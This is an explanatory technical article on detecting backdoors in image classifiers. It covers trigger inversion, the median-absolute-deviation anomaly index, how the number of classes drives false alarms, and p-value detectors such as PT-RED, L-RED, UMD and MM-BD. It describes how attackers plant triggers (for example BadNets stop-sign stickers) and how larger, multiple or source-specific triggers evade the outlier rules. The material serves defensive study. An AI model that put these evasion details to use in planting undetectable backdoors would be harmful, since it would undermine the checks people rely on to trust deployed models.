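# Outlier thresholds and clean reference models for deciding whether a scanned image classifier has a backdoor

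## What a trigger scanner measures and why it needs a threshold

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as types of traffic sign. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour an attacker plants in the classifier so that it assigns any picture containing a certain pattern (the trigger) to a class the attacker chose (the target label). The classifier still labels other pictures as usual. A trigger scanner is software that checks a trained classifier for a backdoor by searching for a small pattern that pushes any picture into one class. If it finds one, somebody must decide whether an attacker planted that weakness or it arose in normal training.

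In the best-known demonstration, *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added the image of a Post-it-sized sticker to some training pictures of US stop signs, relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs and trained a network on the mixture. They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as the sticker. The resulting networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean pictures, so a buyer who tests the model on normal pictures has little reason to reject it. When the team stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, a backdoored network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

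That backdoor affects only stop signs. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues planted a broader one, the kind most scanners look for, in a classifier of 43 types of German traffic sign. A 4 × 4 pixel white square in the bottom right corner of the picture makes the classifier give any sign one chosen label. The square worked 97.4% of the time, and the backdoor lowered the classifier's accuracy by about a third of a percentage point.

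### What the defender has to work with

The defender usually does not have the training pictures, so it cannot search them for stickered ones. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) call this position post-training in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. The defender has only the trained classifier and an independent set of clean pictures from the same classes. A phone user whose app contains a classifier is in this position, and so is a company that outsourced the training or inherited an old system whose data is missing. The clean pictures need not come from the supplier. For a classifier of dog breeds, another public collection of dog photographs will do.

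The defender doesn't know the trigger, the target label, or whether there is a backdoor at all. It can run the model on pictures of its choice and, because it has the weights, compute how the output would shift if any pixel changed a little. Trigger inversion is an optimisation that uses this second ability to search for the smallest pattern that, when applied to clean pictures, makes the model assign them a given label.

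### Trigger inversion, step by step

The version in *Neural Cleanse* is the one that later scanners most often adapt or compare themselves with. It describes a candidate trigger by two arrays. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the picture there. Stamping the trigger on a picture x gives a new picture x′, whose value at row i, column j and colour channel c is

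x′(i,j,c) = (1 − m(i,j)) · x(i,j,c) + m(i,j) · Δ(i,j,c)

The pattern replaces the picture completely where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. The mask of an attacker's sticker contains only zeros and ones. The search also allows values in between because it follows a gradient in small steps, which it couldn't do if the mask could only jump from 0 to 1.

Next the defender picks a label y and treats it as if it were the target label. Over the clean pictures, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

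ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the classifier and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when f gives label y a low probability and close to zero when that probability is close to one. The L1 norm of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, so sixteen fully covered pixels give a norm of 16, as do thirty-two half-covered ones. The first term is lower when the pattern makes the classifier output y, and the second is lower when the pattern is small.

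The weight λ sets how strongly the search favors a small pattern over one that flips more pictures to y. If λ is too low, the search returns a large pattern that flips everything, and if it is too high, the pattern shrinks until it hardly flips anything. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of the clean pictures to y. This also makes the norms comparable across labels, since each one measures the pattern size needed for roughly the same success rate.

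The defender repeats the whole search for every label, because any of them might be the target. For the 43 traffic signs, that yields 43 patterns and 43 trigger norms. This repetition makes the scan slow. On a face classifier with 1,283 labels, one label took 14.6 seconds on average and the full set took 5.2 hours on a single graphics card.

The target label should stand out because it needs a smaller pattern than the other labels. If a planted square of 16 pixels sends every picture to the target label, then the smallest pattern that does so has a norm of 16 or less. For any other label, the search has to find a pattern that overrides the real content of thousands of different pictures, and Wang and colleagues expect that to take many more pixels. The upper bound for the target label follows from the existence of a working trigger, provided the search finds the smallest pattern, but the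 claim about the other labels is an empirical expectation. Most problems with thresholds arise when that expectation fails.

Other scanners measure something slightly different. Xiang and colleagues run a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, or 1,806 searches for 43 classes. They add a faint perturbation to the whole picture, whereas *Neural Cleanse* pastes a patch. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) scans classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. It caps the perturbation at a strength the eye cannot notice, then records how often it succeeds and how low the loss gets. All of these scanners produce a list of numbers that somebody has to interpret.

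### Why the norms do not decide the matter

Trigger inversion always finds a pattern. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the stamped picture is Δ, whatever x was. If the classifier assigns Δ to y, every input stamped this way also goes to y. So a pattern exists for every label the classifier can produce, in clean and trojaned models alike, and the optimiser only has to shrink it. Only the pattern's size, not its existence, can therefore be evidence of an attack.

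Trigger size is an awkward measure. Wang and colleagues compared the triggers in six trojaned models with the patterns their search recovered for the target labels. The last column below gives the recovered norm divided by the number of pixels in the image.

| Trojaned model | Picture size | Norm of planted trigger | Norm of recovered pattern | Recovered share of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 28 × 28 | 16 | 12.00 | 1.5% |
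| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 32 × 32 | 16 | 14.71 | 1.4% |
| Faces from YouTube | 55 × 47 | 25 | 22.79 | 0.9% |
| Faces of public figures (PubFig) | 224 × 224 | 576 | 171.11 | 0.3% |
| Faces, square trigger | 224 × 224 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.6% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 224 × 224 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 1.1% |

No single number of pixels could serve as a cutoff for all six, because the recovered norms run from 12 to 574 and differ by a factor of more than four even as a share of the picture. The recovered pattern can also be far smaller than the planted one, so knowing which stickers attackers favour would not provide a cutoff either. Attackers can also raise the norm by planting a larger trigger. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square on the traffic signs beyond 14 × 14 pixels, the norm for the target label rose until it blended in with those of the untouched labels.

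Clean models can also have labels that need only a small trigger. A natural trigger is a small pattern that acts like a trigger in a model nobody attacked, usually because it carries real features of the class it leads to. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found one in a standard VGG16 image classifier from the official PyTorch website. The patch covers 0.9% of the picture and makes the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, to a single class. Its area would put it in the middle of the table above. The comparison is rough, since the datasets differ and the patch falls short of the 99% success that *Neural Cleanse* requires, but it is enough to rule out a cutoff on area alone. Tao and colleagues examined 56 normally trained models, some of them for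 text, and every one had at least one weakness resembling a known type of backdoor attack.

Whether a scanner is wrong to flag a clean model with a natural trigger depends partly on the purpose of the scan. Tao and colleagues argue that natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either, and Wang and colleagues regard a wrongly flagged label as a useful warning that the label is vulnerable. That is reasonable for an owner who wants a more robust model. But for a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, an alarm over a natural trigger is a false positive, and studies of backdoor detection nearly always count it as one.

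### Two kinds of error, and a score that ignores the threshold

A scanner can flag a clean model or miss a trojaned one. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags, and the detection rate is the share of trojaned models it flags. Loosening the cutoff for what counts as "abnormally small" catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models.

The experiment in *CLIP-Inspector* shows why detection and false-alarm rates need to be reported separately. Jindal and colleagues scanned 50 models, 10 clean and 40 with backdoors, and the scanner classified 47 of them correctly, an accuracy of 94%. It missed two backdoors and flagged one clean model, so its detection rate was 38 out of 40, or 95%, and its false-alarm rate was 1 out of 10. A scanner that flagged every model would have reached 80% accuracy on the same set with a false-alarm rate of 100%. Ten clean models are also too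 few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to about 45%.

Researchers often avoid choosing a cutoff by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 100% is perfect ordering and 50% is chance. Jindal and colleagues report an AUC of 97.3%, which means that the trojaned model scored higher in about 389 of the 400 possible pairings. *Neural Cleanse*, adapted to the same models, had an AUC of 49.5%. It searches for compact patches, but several of the backdoors in this test spread faintly over the whole picture.

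The largest public test of such detectors also moved to this measure. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, built 19,264 models of many kinds, roughly half of them trojaned, and had outside teams try to identify the trojaned ones. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams then spent much of their effort adjusting their stated probabilities, so the programme switched to AUC to reward the ability to separate trojaned models from clean ones. AUC is a sensible way to compare detectors, but it doesn't provide the cutoff a defender needs to judge a single model. The same report calls false positives "a major issue" throughout the programme. One reason it gives is that a network that consistently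 misclassifies some category may have a trojan or may simply be badly trained.

### Abnormally small compared with what?

A cutoff needs a standard of comparison, and there are two options. The first is to compare each label with the others in the same model. Wang and colleagues do this with the 43 norms from the traffic-sign classifier, checking whether any lies far below the rest. Their anomaly index measures each label's distance from the median in units of the typical spread, and they flag a label if its index exceeds 2. The other labels serve as the control group, on the assumption that an attacker has left most of them alone. Comparing labels within one model avoids the problem of scale, because picture size and the general difficulty of the task affect all of its labels together. The method also needs no models besides the one under test.

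The other standard is a set of different models known to be clean, often alongside others known to be trojaned. The defender runs the same scanner on all of them and sets the cutoff based on the clean models' scores. Jindal and colleagues offer both options for the same score. By default, their scanner flags a model when its most suspicious class scores at least 2 standard deviations above the model's average class score. If a small set of labelled models is available, they advise replacing the 2 with the value that maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. They would reuse that value only for scans with the same number of classes and the same supply of pictures.

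A team from the University of California San Diego took a similar approach within TrojAI, with a detector that reads the weights of a network's last layer without searching for a trigger. The basic method tests whether one class is an outlier compared with the model's other classes. Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in those weights differs between architectures and datasets, and that a large collection of clean and trojaned networks makes it possible to set a suitable threshold for each architecture and dataset.

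Researchers disagree about whether a defender can get such a collection. TrojAI supplied one, with 1,000 labelled models for the first round of image classifiers in 2020. Xiang and colleagues, writing when the programme had just been announced, called such labelled examples unrealistic in practice and built their method to work without them. TrojAI later moved partway towards their view by releasing progressively fewer training models, in some rounds only one clean and one trojaned, to bring the test closer to real conditions. A defender with enough computing power can train its own reference models, known as shadow models, when the classifier uses a common architecture and a public dataset. If a supplier trained the classifier on private data, the defender can only train substitutes and hope that they behave similarly.

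Clean reference models are worth considering, despite the extra work, because of natural triggers. Even in a clean classifier, a small trigger can sometimes be enough to push images into one particular class. Compared with the model's other classes, that class looks just like a backdoor's target label. The scanned model alone can't show how often this happens in clean models, but other clean models can be used to estimate the frequency, as long as they resemble the scanned one.

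## The median-absolute-deviation anomaly index, step by step

Wang and colleagues compute the anomaly index from the list of trigger norms, one for each label, in five steps:

1. Take the median M of all the norms.
2. For each label i, compute the distance |nᵢ − M| between its norm nᵢ and the median.
3. Take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
4. Divide each label's distance by 1.4826 times the MAD. The result is the label's anomaly index.
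5. Flag every label that has an index above 2 and a norm below the median. If there is at least one such label, treat the model as trojaned.

In symbols, the index of label i is

Aᵢ = |nᵢ − M| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The last step ignores labels with unusually large norms because they are hard to reach, whereas a trigger makes its target label easier to reach. A model's anomaly index is the anomaly index of the label with the smallest norm, and Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) write the formula in that form in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*.

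In an invented example, a classifier has ten labels. Nine have norms of 85, 88, 92, 95, 100, 105, 110, 120 and 130, and the tenth, the target label of a backdoor, has a norm of 20. The two middle norms are 95 and 100, so the median is 97.5. In ascending order, the distances from the median are 2.5, 2.5, 5.5, 7.5, 9.5, 12.5, 12.5, 22.5, 32.5 and 77.5. The middle two are 9.5 and 12.5, so the MAD is 11. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 16.3. The tenth label's index is 77.5 divided by 16.3, or 4.75, so the rule flags it. The label with a norm of 130 has an index of 1.99, but the rule would not flag it even if its norm were 200, because the rule flags only low norms.

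Suppose instead that the model is clean and the tenth label has a norm of 60 because its class has features that easily override the rest of a picture. The median and the MAD stay the same, since 60 is still the lowest value. The label's index is 37.5 divided by 16.3, or 2.30, so the rule flags the clean model too. With the other nine norms unchanged, the rule would flag any tenth norm below about 64.9. A cutoff of 3 would separate the two invented models, but nothing in the calculation justifies choosing 3, and a real backdoor with a larger trigger could also have an index of 2.30.

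### Where 1.4826 and 2 come from

The constant turns a MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation, on the assumption that the norms follow a normal distribution. In a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the MAD is the distance q for which half of all values lie between −q and q. If Φ(q) is the share of values below q, the share between −q and q is Φ(q) − Φ(−q). The distribution is symmetric, so Φ(−q) = 1 − Φ(q), and the condition becomes

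2Φ(q) − 1 = 0.5, or Φ(q) = 0.75

So q is the 75th percentile of the standard normal distribution, about 0.6745. For normally distributed data, the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1.4826 (1/0.6745) times the MAD. Some software multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 before returning it. According to R Documentation's *Median Absolute Deviation*, the MAD function in the statistical language R does this by default, so it would return 16.3 for the ten norms above, while the definition used here gives 11.

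After this conversion, the index is measured in standard deviations. A threshold of 2 is conventional because about 95% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Wang and colleagues write that a label with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier, and Qiu and colleagues restate this as a probability of more than 95% that the model has a backdoor. Neither statement follows from the normal distribution, because the 95% is the share of ordinary labels that stay within the limits. The probability of a backdoor when some label's index exceeds 2 also depends on how common backdoors are and how many labels were tested.

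The constant is also slightly too small for short lists, because its derivation assumes infinitely many values. *Finite-sample bias-correction factors for the median absolute deviation* (Akinshin, 2022) uses simulations to estimate the unbiased constant at about 1.62 for ten values and 1.51 for 43. With ten labels, the usual constant makes the estimated standard deviation about 9% too small on average, which inflates every index. This bias is minor compared with the other problems. Correcting it lowers the easy class's index in the example from 2.30 to 2.10, which is still above the cutoff.

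### Why the rule uses the median

An outlier distorts both the mean and the standard deviation, which weakens the simpler rule of counting how many standard deviations a label's norm lies below the mean. In the example, the norms of the nine untouched labels have a standard deviation of 15.1. Adding the target label's norm of 20 raises it to 29.8, and the target then lies only 2.50 standard deviations below the mean. The same addition raises the MAD from 10 to 11.

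If the attacker also plants a backdoor for a second label, lowering its norm from 85 to 20, both targets lie 1.79 standard deviations below the mean, and a cutoff of 2 misses them. Their anomaly index is 4.75, which is still above the cutoff.

Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the share of the data that can take arbitrarily large values before an estimate becomes useless. The standard deviation has a breakdown point of zero, since a single bad value is enough. The MAD has a breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible for a measure of spread (Akinshin, 2022, *Quantile absolute deviation*). Wang and colleagues cite a 1974 paper by Hampel for this property. Hampel traced the MAD to Gauss, who had mentioned it and dismissed it as inefficient.

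On normally distributed data, the MAD has an efficiency of about 37%, so it needs roughly 2.7 times as many values as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally well. A classifier with 1,283 labels has enough values for this, but with ten labels the MAD depends on a couple of norms near the middle of the list, and a small change in those norms alters every index.

Not all newer scanners use the median. Jindal and colleagues' default rule counts standard deviations above the mean class score, which brings back the older weakness. If three classes in a ten-class model tie for the highest score, none of them can be more than about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, however high they score, so the default cutoff of 2 cannot flag them.

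### The original experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the index on six trojaned models and their clean counterparts. The models ranged from a digit classifier with 10 labels to two face classifiers with 2,622 each. Every trojaned model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. In each trojaned model, the target label's norm was well below that of every untouched label. The separation also held when the team ran the search on half of the test images instead of the training images, which is closer to what a defender has.

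The experiment's six comparisons involve only five different clean models. Two comparisons share a clean model because the two largest trojaned models came from another research group, which had planted different backdoors in the same face classifier. None of the five clean models produced a false alarm, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from zero to about 52%.

The index also flagged labels that nobody had attacked. In the backdoored YouTube face classifier, which has 1,283 labels, it flagged the target label and 23 others. In Trojan Square, one of the two largest models, it wrongly flagged one label. Both models did have a backdoor, so neither was a false alarm at the model level, but someone looking for the target label in the YouTube classifier would start with 24 candidates. Ranking them by norm would help, because the true target had the smallest norm.

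Wang and colleagues do not regard the wrongly flagged labels as a practical problem. They treat them as a useful warning and offer a repair that works on any flagged label. They stamp the recovered pattern on some clean pictures, keep the pictures' correct labels, and train the model a little further so that it learns to ignore the pattern. Repairing the wrongly flagged labels as well lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

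Still, the 23 labels are odd, because the clean YouTube classifier covers the same 1,283 people and had an index below 2, so none of its labels exceeded the threshold. Either training in the backdoor made some other labels easier to reach, or the set of easily reached labels varies between training runs. One clean model and one trojaned model aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The number of wrongly flagged labels also depends on how the defender runs the search. A full scan of the largest models would take up to 17 days, so Wang and colleagues devised a faster version. It relies on the fact that the search finds a rough pattern in its first few steps and then refines it. The faster version ranks all labels by norm after each step and tracks the 100 lowest. It stops once more than 50 of those 100 stay the same from one step to the next, ten times in a row. It then runs the full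 search only on the 100 lowest labels and on another 100 chosen at random to estimate the ordinary spread.

On the YouTube classifier, the shortcut took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. The anomaly index was 3.92, against 3.91 for the full scan, so the shortcut made practically no difference to the verdict. But it wrongly flagged 9 labels, compared with 23 for the full scan. All the results for the 2,622-label models come from the shortcut.

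The index did much worse in a later test of the same code. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one trojaned model for each of four deep architectures, on the traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The trigger was a plain white shape covering 3.5% of the picture, well within what *Neural Cleanse* should handle. The index classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs. It was above 2 for both models in two pairs and below 2 for both in the other five, so it detected 3 of the 8 trojaned models and falsely flagged 2 of the 8 clean ones. The gap between clean and trojaned models also tended to shrink as the networks got deeper. Qiu and colleagues suspect that trigger inversion works less well on deep networks, in which case no choice of cutoff would fix the problem, because the norms carry too little information.

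### When several labels are targets

Wang and colleagues assume that most labels have no backdoor, reasoning that an attacker wants to stay hidden and that planting many backdoors in one model raises the risk that somebody notices one. But an attacker faces few technical obstacles to planting many. When the team planted a separate trigger for every label, the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig face classifiers kept their accuracy. The triggers began to fail only in the YouTube classifier, once more than 15.6% of its labels had one.

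Each row below adds one more target label to the ten-label example by lowering the smallest untouched norm to 20, and shows how the index changes.

| Target labels | Median norm | MAD | Index of each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 11 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 11 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 27.5 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |

The rule misses all the backdoors once there are four, even though the MAD's breakdown point is 50%. A breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite. Well before half the labels are targets, the MAD is large enough that the rule no longer flags a norm of 20.

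Real models behave in much the same way. Wang and colleagues could detect up to 3 target labels out of 10 in the digit classifier, 24 out of 65 in the PubFig one and 375 out of 1,283 in the YouTube one. In the traffic-sign classifier, detection became very difficult beyond 8 out of 43, or 18.6%, so the limit can lie far below one half. Trigger inversion still recovered the right trigger for every target in these models, and every target had a smaller norm than every untouched label. A person looking at the sorted norms might well notice two groups, but the index can't show them because it reduces the whole list to one centre and one spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the recovered patterns by eye.

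If every label is a target, the labels don't form two groups for the index to separate. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports tests of four versions of such an attack. The largest index in each model was between 1.22 and 1.80, so all four models passed as clean. All the norms in such a model may be tiny, but comparing them with each other cannot reveal that.

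*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack with several triggers, each with its own target label. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model had an index of 1.65, which was higher than a clean model's 1.32 but still below the cutoff. On another set of photographs, the same kind of attack targeted labels 0, 1 and 2, and the index flagged labels 0, 2 and 7. A defender would have been right to reject that model, but repairing only the flagged labels would have left the backdoor for label 1 in place.

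Backdoors that work only on pictures from one source class cause a different failure. The search looks for a pattern that moves pictures from all classes to the target label, but the attacker's trigger moves only those from the source class, so the norm need not be small. When *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* tested this with label 7 as the target, *Neural Cleanse* flagged labels 0, 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues had foreseen the problem and proposed searching separately for every pair of source and target labels, then applying the same outlier rule to the pairs' norms. This worked on a digit classifier with one such backdoor. They think a divide-and-conquer scheme could avoid most of the extra computation.

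### Few labels, similar norms and skewed norms

Qiu and colleagues prove that the index is useless for a classifier with two labels. The median of the two norms is halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and the MAD equals that distance. Each label's index is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the norms are. A classifier that sorts scans into healthy and diseased would pass this test even if changing a single pixel made it label every scan healthy.

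The index is hardly more reliable with three labels. The median is then the middle norm, and the MAD is the distance from the median to the nearer of the other two norms. Suppose a target label has a norm of 20 and the two untouched labels have norms of 100 and 130. The MAD is 30 and the target's index is 1.80, so the rule misses an obvious backdoor. If a clean model has norms of 97, 100 and 101, the MAD is 1 and the first label's index is 2.02, so the rule flags the model because of a pattern only 3% smaller than the next.

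That second failure can happen with any number of labels, because the index divides by the spread. When most labels have similar norms, the MAD is small and a trivial difference produces a large index. For example, if ten clean labels have norms of 96, 98, 99, 99, 100, 100, 100, 101, 101 and 102, the MAD is again 1 and the label at 96 has an index of 2.70. That is higher than the index of the easy class at 60 in the earlier example, although this label's norm is only 4% below the median.

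If more than half of the values are identical, the MAD is zero, and the index is undefined for those values and infinite for all others. Exact ties should be rare among trigger norms, which are sums of many fractional mask values, but near-ties have almost the same effect. Akinshin describes a simple safeguard, setting a minimum value for the MAD. To choose that minimum for trigger norms, the defender would have to decide what difference in pattern size matters, which can't be determined from one model's norms.

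Skewed norms are a problem even with many labels and an adequate spread. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that norms cannot be negative and have an asymmetric distribution, but say the MAD also works for asymmetric distributions, citing a 1993 paper by Rousseeuw and Croux. That may justify the MAD as a measure of spread, but the percentage associated with a cutoff of 2 still comes from the normal distribution. In Akinshin's example of a Pareto distribution, which has a very long upper tail, only 77.6% of values lie within 2 × 1.4826 MADs of the median, compared with 95.5% for a normal distribution.

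In the Pareto example, all the values outside those limits are large, and *Neural Cleanse* would ignore them. The rule would therefore raise no false alarms there, but it couldn't detect anything either. Since a norm cannot fall below zero, the index of a label below the median cannot exceed M / (1.4826 · MAD). If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, this maximum is below the cutoff of 2, and the rule cannot flag any label, even one that needs no trigger at all. The maximum is about 6 in the ten-label example, but only 1.63 for the Pareto distribution. If the long tail is on the small side instead, ordinary labels cross the cutoff more often than the normal distribution predicts.

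## How the number of classes changes the false-alarm rate, and thresholds that adapt to it

Even if trigger norms followed a normal distribution exactly, a cutoff of 2 would flag far more than 5% of clean models, because the 5% rate applies to each label separately. A scan of the traffic-sign classifier compares 43 values with the cutoff and flags the model if any of them crosses it.

Only small norms count, and a normal value has a 2.275% chance of lying more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the labels are independent, the chance that at least one of N labels crosses the cutoff in a clean model is

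1 − 0.97725^N

The chance that at least one label in a clean classifier crosses the outlier threshold is 21% for 10 labels, 63% for 43 and 90% for 100. With 1,283 labels, about 29 would cross it on average.

These rates show that the true probability can be much lower than the 95% that Qiu and colleagues attach to an index above 2. Suppose that half of all scanned models have a backdoor and that the scanner catches every one. By the formula above, 83% of the alarms on ten-label models would be correct, 61% of those on 43-label models and 53% of those on 100-label models. With 100 labels, the defender learns almost nothing from an alarm, since the chance of a backdoor was already 50% before the scan.

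The formula also treats the spread of the norms as known, but the scanner estimates it with the MAD. The standard error of that estimate is roughly 37% of the true spread with ten normally distributed values, and about 18% with 43. If the estimate for a ten-label model is 30% too small, the nominal cutoff of 2 is effectively 1.4, and the false-alarm rate rises from 21% to 57%. If the estimate is 30% too large, the rate falls to 5%. If these two errors were equally likely, the average rate would be 31%, still above 21%.

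Real norms aren't normally distributed, and they aren't independent, because all the norms of one model come from the same network and the same clean pictures. These percentages are therefore only a benchmark, and real false-alarm rates can be far from them. In *Neural Cleanse*, the backdoored YouTube face classifier had 23 wrongly flagged labels, not far from the expected 29, but the clean one had none, which would be practically impossible with 1,283 independent normal values.

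### A cutoff that rises with the number of labels

One remedy is to fix the false-alarm rate for the whole model and work back to the cutoff. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, do this under the assumption that the N scores of a clean model are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest of them stays below a cutoff θ with probability Φ(θ)^N, where Φ(θ) is the share of a standard normal distribution below θ. Setting this probability equal to 1 − β, where β is the false-alarm rate the defender will accept, gives

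θ(β, N) = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

For β = 0.05, the cutoff is about 2.57 for 10 scores, 3.04 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. It rises slowly because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. Xiang, Xiong and Li point out that *Neural Cleanse*'s cutoff of 2 is roughly what the formula gives for a single score and β = 0.025.

The higher cutoff would give the right result for both versions of the invented ten-label classifier from the previous section. The clean version, whose easy class has an index of 2.30, would pass, and the backdoored one, at 4.75, would still be flagged. But raising the cutoff can also make the scan miss real backdoors. The backdoored YouTube classifier had an index of 3.91 in the full scan, so a cutoff of 3.94 would narrowly miss it.

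UMD applies the formula to pairs of classes rather than to one norm per label. It searches for a separate pattern for every pair of source and target classes, which makes 90 pairs for ten classes, and then selects a group of pairs whose patterns also work on one another. Its score is the distance between the group's median and the median of the remaining pairs, divided by the MAD of the remaining pairs. N is the number of remaining pairs. For ten classes, N is between 80 and 87 and the cutoff is about 3.2. For 43 classes, N is close to 1,800 and the cutoff is about 4.0.

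The score also uses the reciprocal of each pattern's size, so a small pattern produces a large number. This removes the ceiling on the ordinary index. In the invented example, taking reciprocals raises the index of the real target label from 4.75 to 23.6, but it also raises the index of the clean model's easy class from 2.30 to 3.80, above the corrected cutoff of 2.57. A correction that works on the sizes can therefore fail on their reciprocals, because the sizes and their reciprocals can't both be normally distributed.

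### Fitting the null distribution instead of assuming it

The alternative is to use the scanned model itself to estimate the null distribution, which is the distribution of scores when there is no backdoor. Xiang and colleagues did this in their 2019 work on post-training detection. Later papers call their detector PT-RED.

PT-RED also runs one search for every ordered pair of classes and takes the reciprocal of each pattern's size. With K classes there are K(K − 1) reciprocals, and the largest are the most suspicious. If the attacker chose a single target label, at most K − 1 pairs can belong to the backdoor, so the detector sets aside the K − 1 largest reciprocals. For ten classes, this leaves 81 of the 90. The detector then fits the remaining reciprocals with a Gamma distribution, a two-parameter family for positive numbers with a tail to the right.

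The nine values set aside may be ordinary. If they are, fitting a Gamma distribution to the other 81 as if they were a complete sample would make the tail too short. The detector therefore fits the distribution on the condition that every value lies below the smallest one set aside. It finds the Gamma distribution that best matches the 81 values when cut off at that point, then uses the full distribution, including its upper end.

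The last step is an order-statistic p-value, the probability that the most extreme of all the scores would be at least this extreme if there were no backdoor. If G(r) is the share of the fitted distribution below r, and r_max is the largest reciprocal, then

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

The detector flags the model if p is below 0.05. The exponent serves the same purpose as N in UMD's formula. With 90 pairs, p falls below 0.05 only if fewer than 1 in 1,755 values drawn from the fitted distribution would exceed r_max. A sample of 81 values is too small to provide direct evidence about events that rare, so the verdict depends on whether the Gamma family has the right shape in the far tail.

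Xiang and colleagues trained 25 clean models on CIFAR-10. PT-RED flagged none of them, while *Neural Cleanse* flagged between 1 and 7, depending on its settings. PT-RED's detection rate depended heavily on leaving the suspicious values out of the fit. When the team fitted the distribution to all 90 reciprocals, the detection rates on three groups of 25 trojaned models fell from 92%, 92% and 100% to 48%, 44% and 52%, because the backdoor's own values stretched the tail.

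The p-values were still not calibrated. If they were, a cutoff of 0.2 would flag about 5 of the 25 clean models and would flag none only 0.4% of the time, but the main version of the detector flagged none. The average p-value was 0.59 instead of 0.5. Xiang and colleagues explain that few of the clean models' reciprocals fell in the tail of the fitted Gamma distribution. The mismatch made the detector flag fewer clean models than expected here, but more elsewhere.

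### Fewer scores and simpler fits

With K classes, searching every source-target pair takes K(K − 1) searches, which is slow, and each search needs enough images of its source class. With few images, a small pattern may be enough to cause misclassification even for a pair that nobody attacked. *L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) instead runs one search per target label, which gives K scores. During each search, it shifts weight towards source classes whose images are easier to push to the target label. It then fits a Gamma distribution to the reciprocals of the scores, leaving out the largest, r_max, and computes p = 1 − G(r_max)^K, where G is the fitted cumulative distribution function.

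The comparison of L-RED and PT-RED covers ten clean CIFAR-10 models. With eight pictures per class, L-RED flagged none of them and PT-RED flagged three. With two pictures per class, L-RED flagged one. In an earlier experiment with 100 pictures per class, PT-RED flagged none of 25 clean models. The network and some settings also differed between the two experiments, so the number of pictures may not fully explain the difference. But both used the same p-value formula, so the formula evidently doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate by itself.

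A later detector, *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), applies the same kind of test without trigger inversion. For each class, it searches for the input that gives the class the largest lead, or margin, over every other class in the network's raw output scores. The search starts from random images and needs no clean ones. A backdoor's target label is expected to have an unusually large margin. MM-BD fits a Gamma distribution to all the margins except the largest and uses K − 1 as the exponent.

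With ten classes, MM-BD has to estimate both parameters of its Gamma distribution from nine margins, and the p-value is below 0.05 only if the largest margin falls in the top 1/176 of that distribution. With two classes, only one margin remains, which is not enough to fit the distribution, so MM-BD is as useless as the ordinary index.

When Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on clean models, it flagged 4 of 30 for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, none of 30 for CIFAR-100, which has 100, and none of 10 for TinyImageNet, which has 200. They attribute the false alarms on CIFAR-10 to having too few margins. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet results fit that explanation, but MM-BD also flagged 3 of 30 traffic-sign models, which have 43 classes. The team suspects that the unequal number of training pictures per sign is responsible.

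They also varied the cutoff on CIFAR-10. The false-alarm rate was 11.3% at cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.02, 6.7% at 0.01, and zero at 0.005. Over the same range, the detection rate dropped from 91.3% to 82.3%. A defender could choose 0.005 based on these results, but only because someone had already run the detector on models known to be clean.

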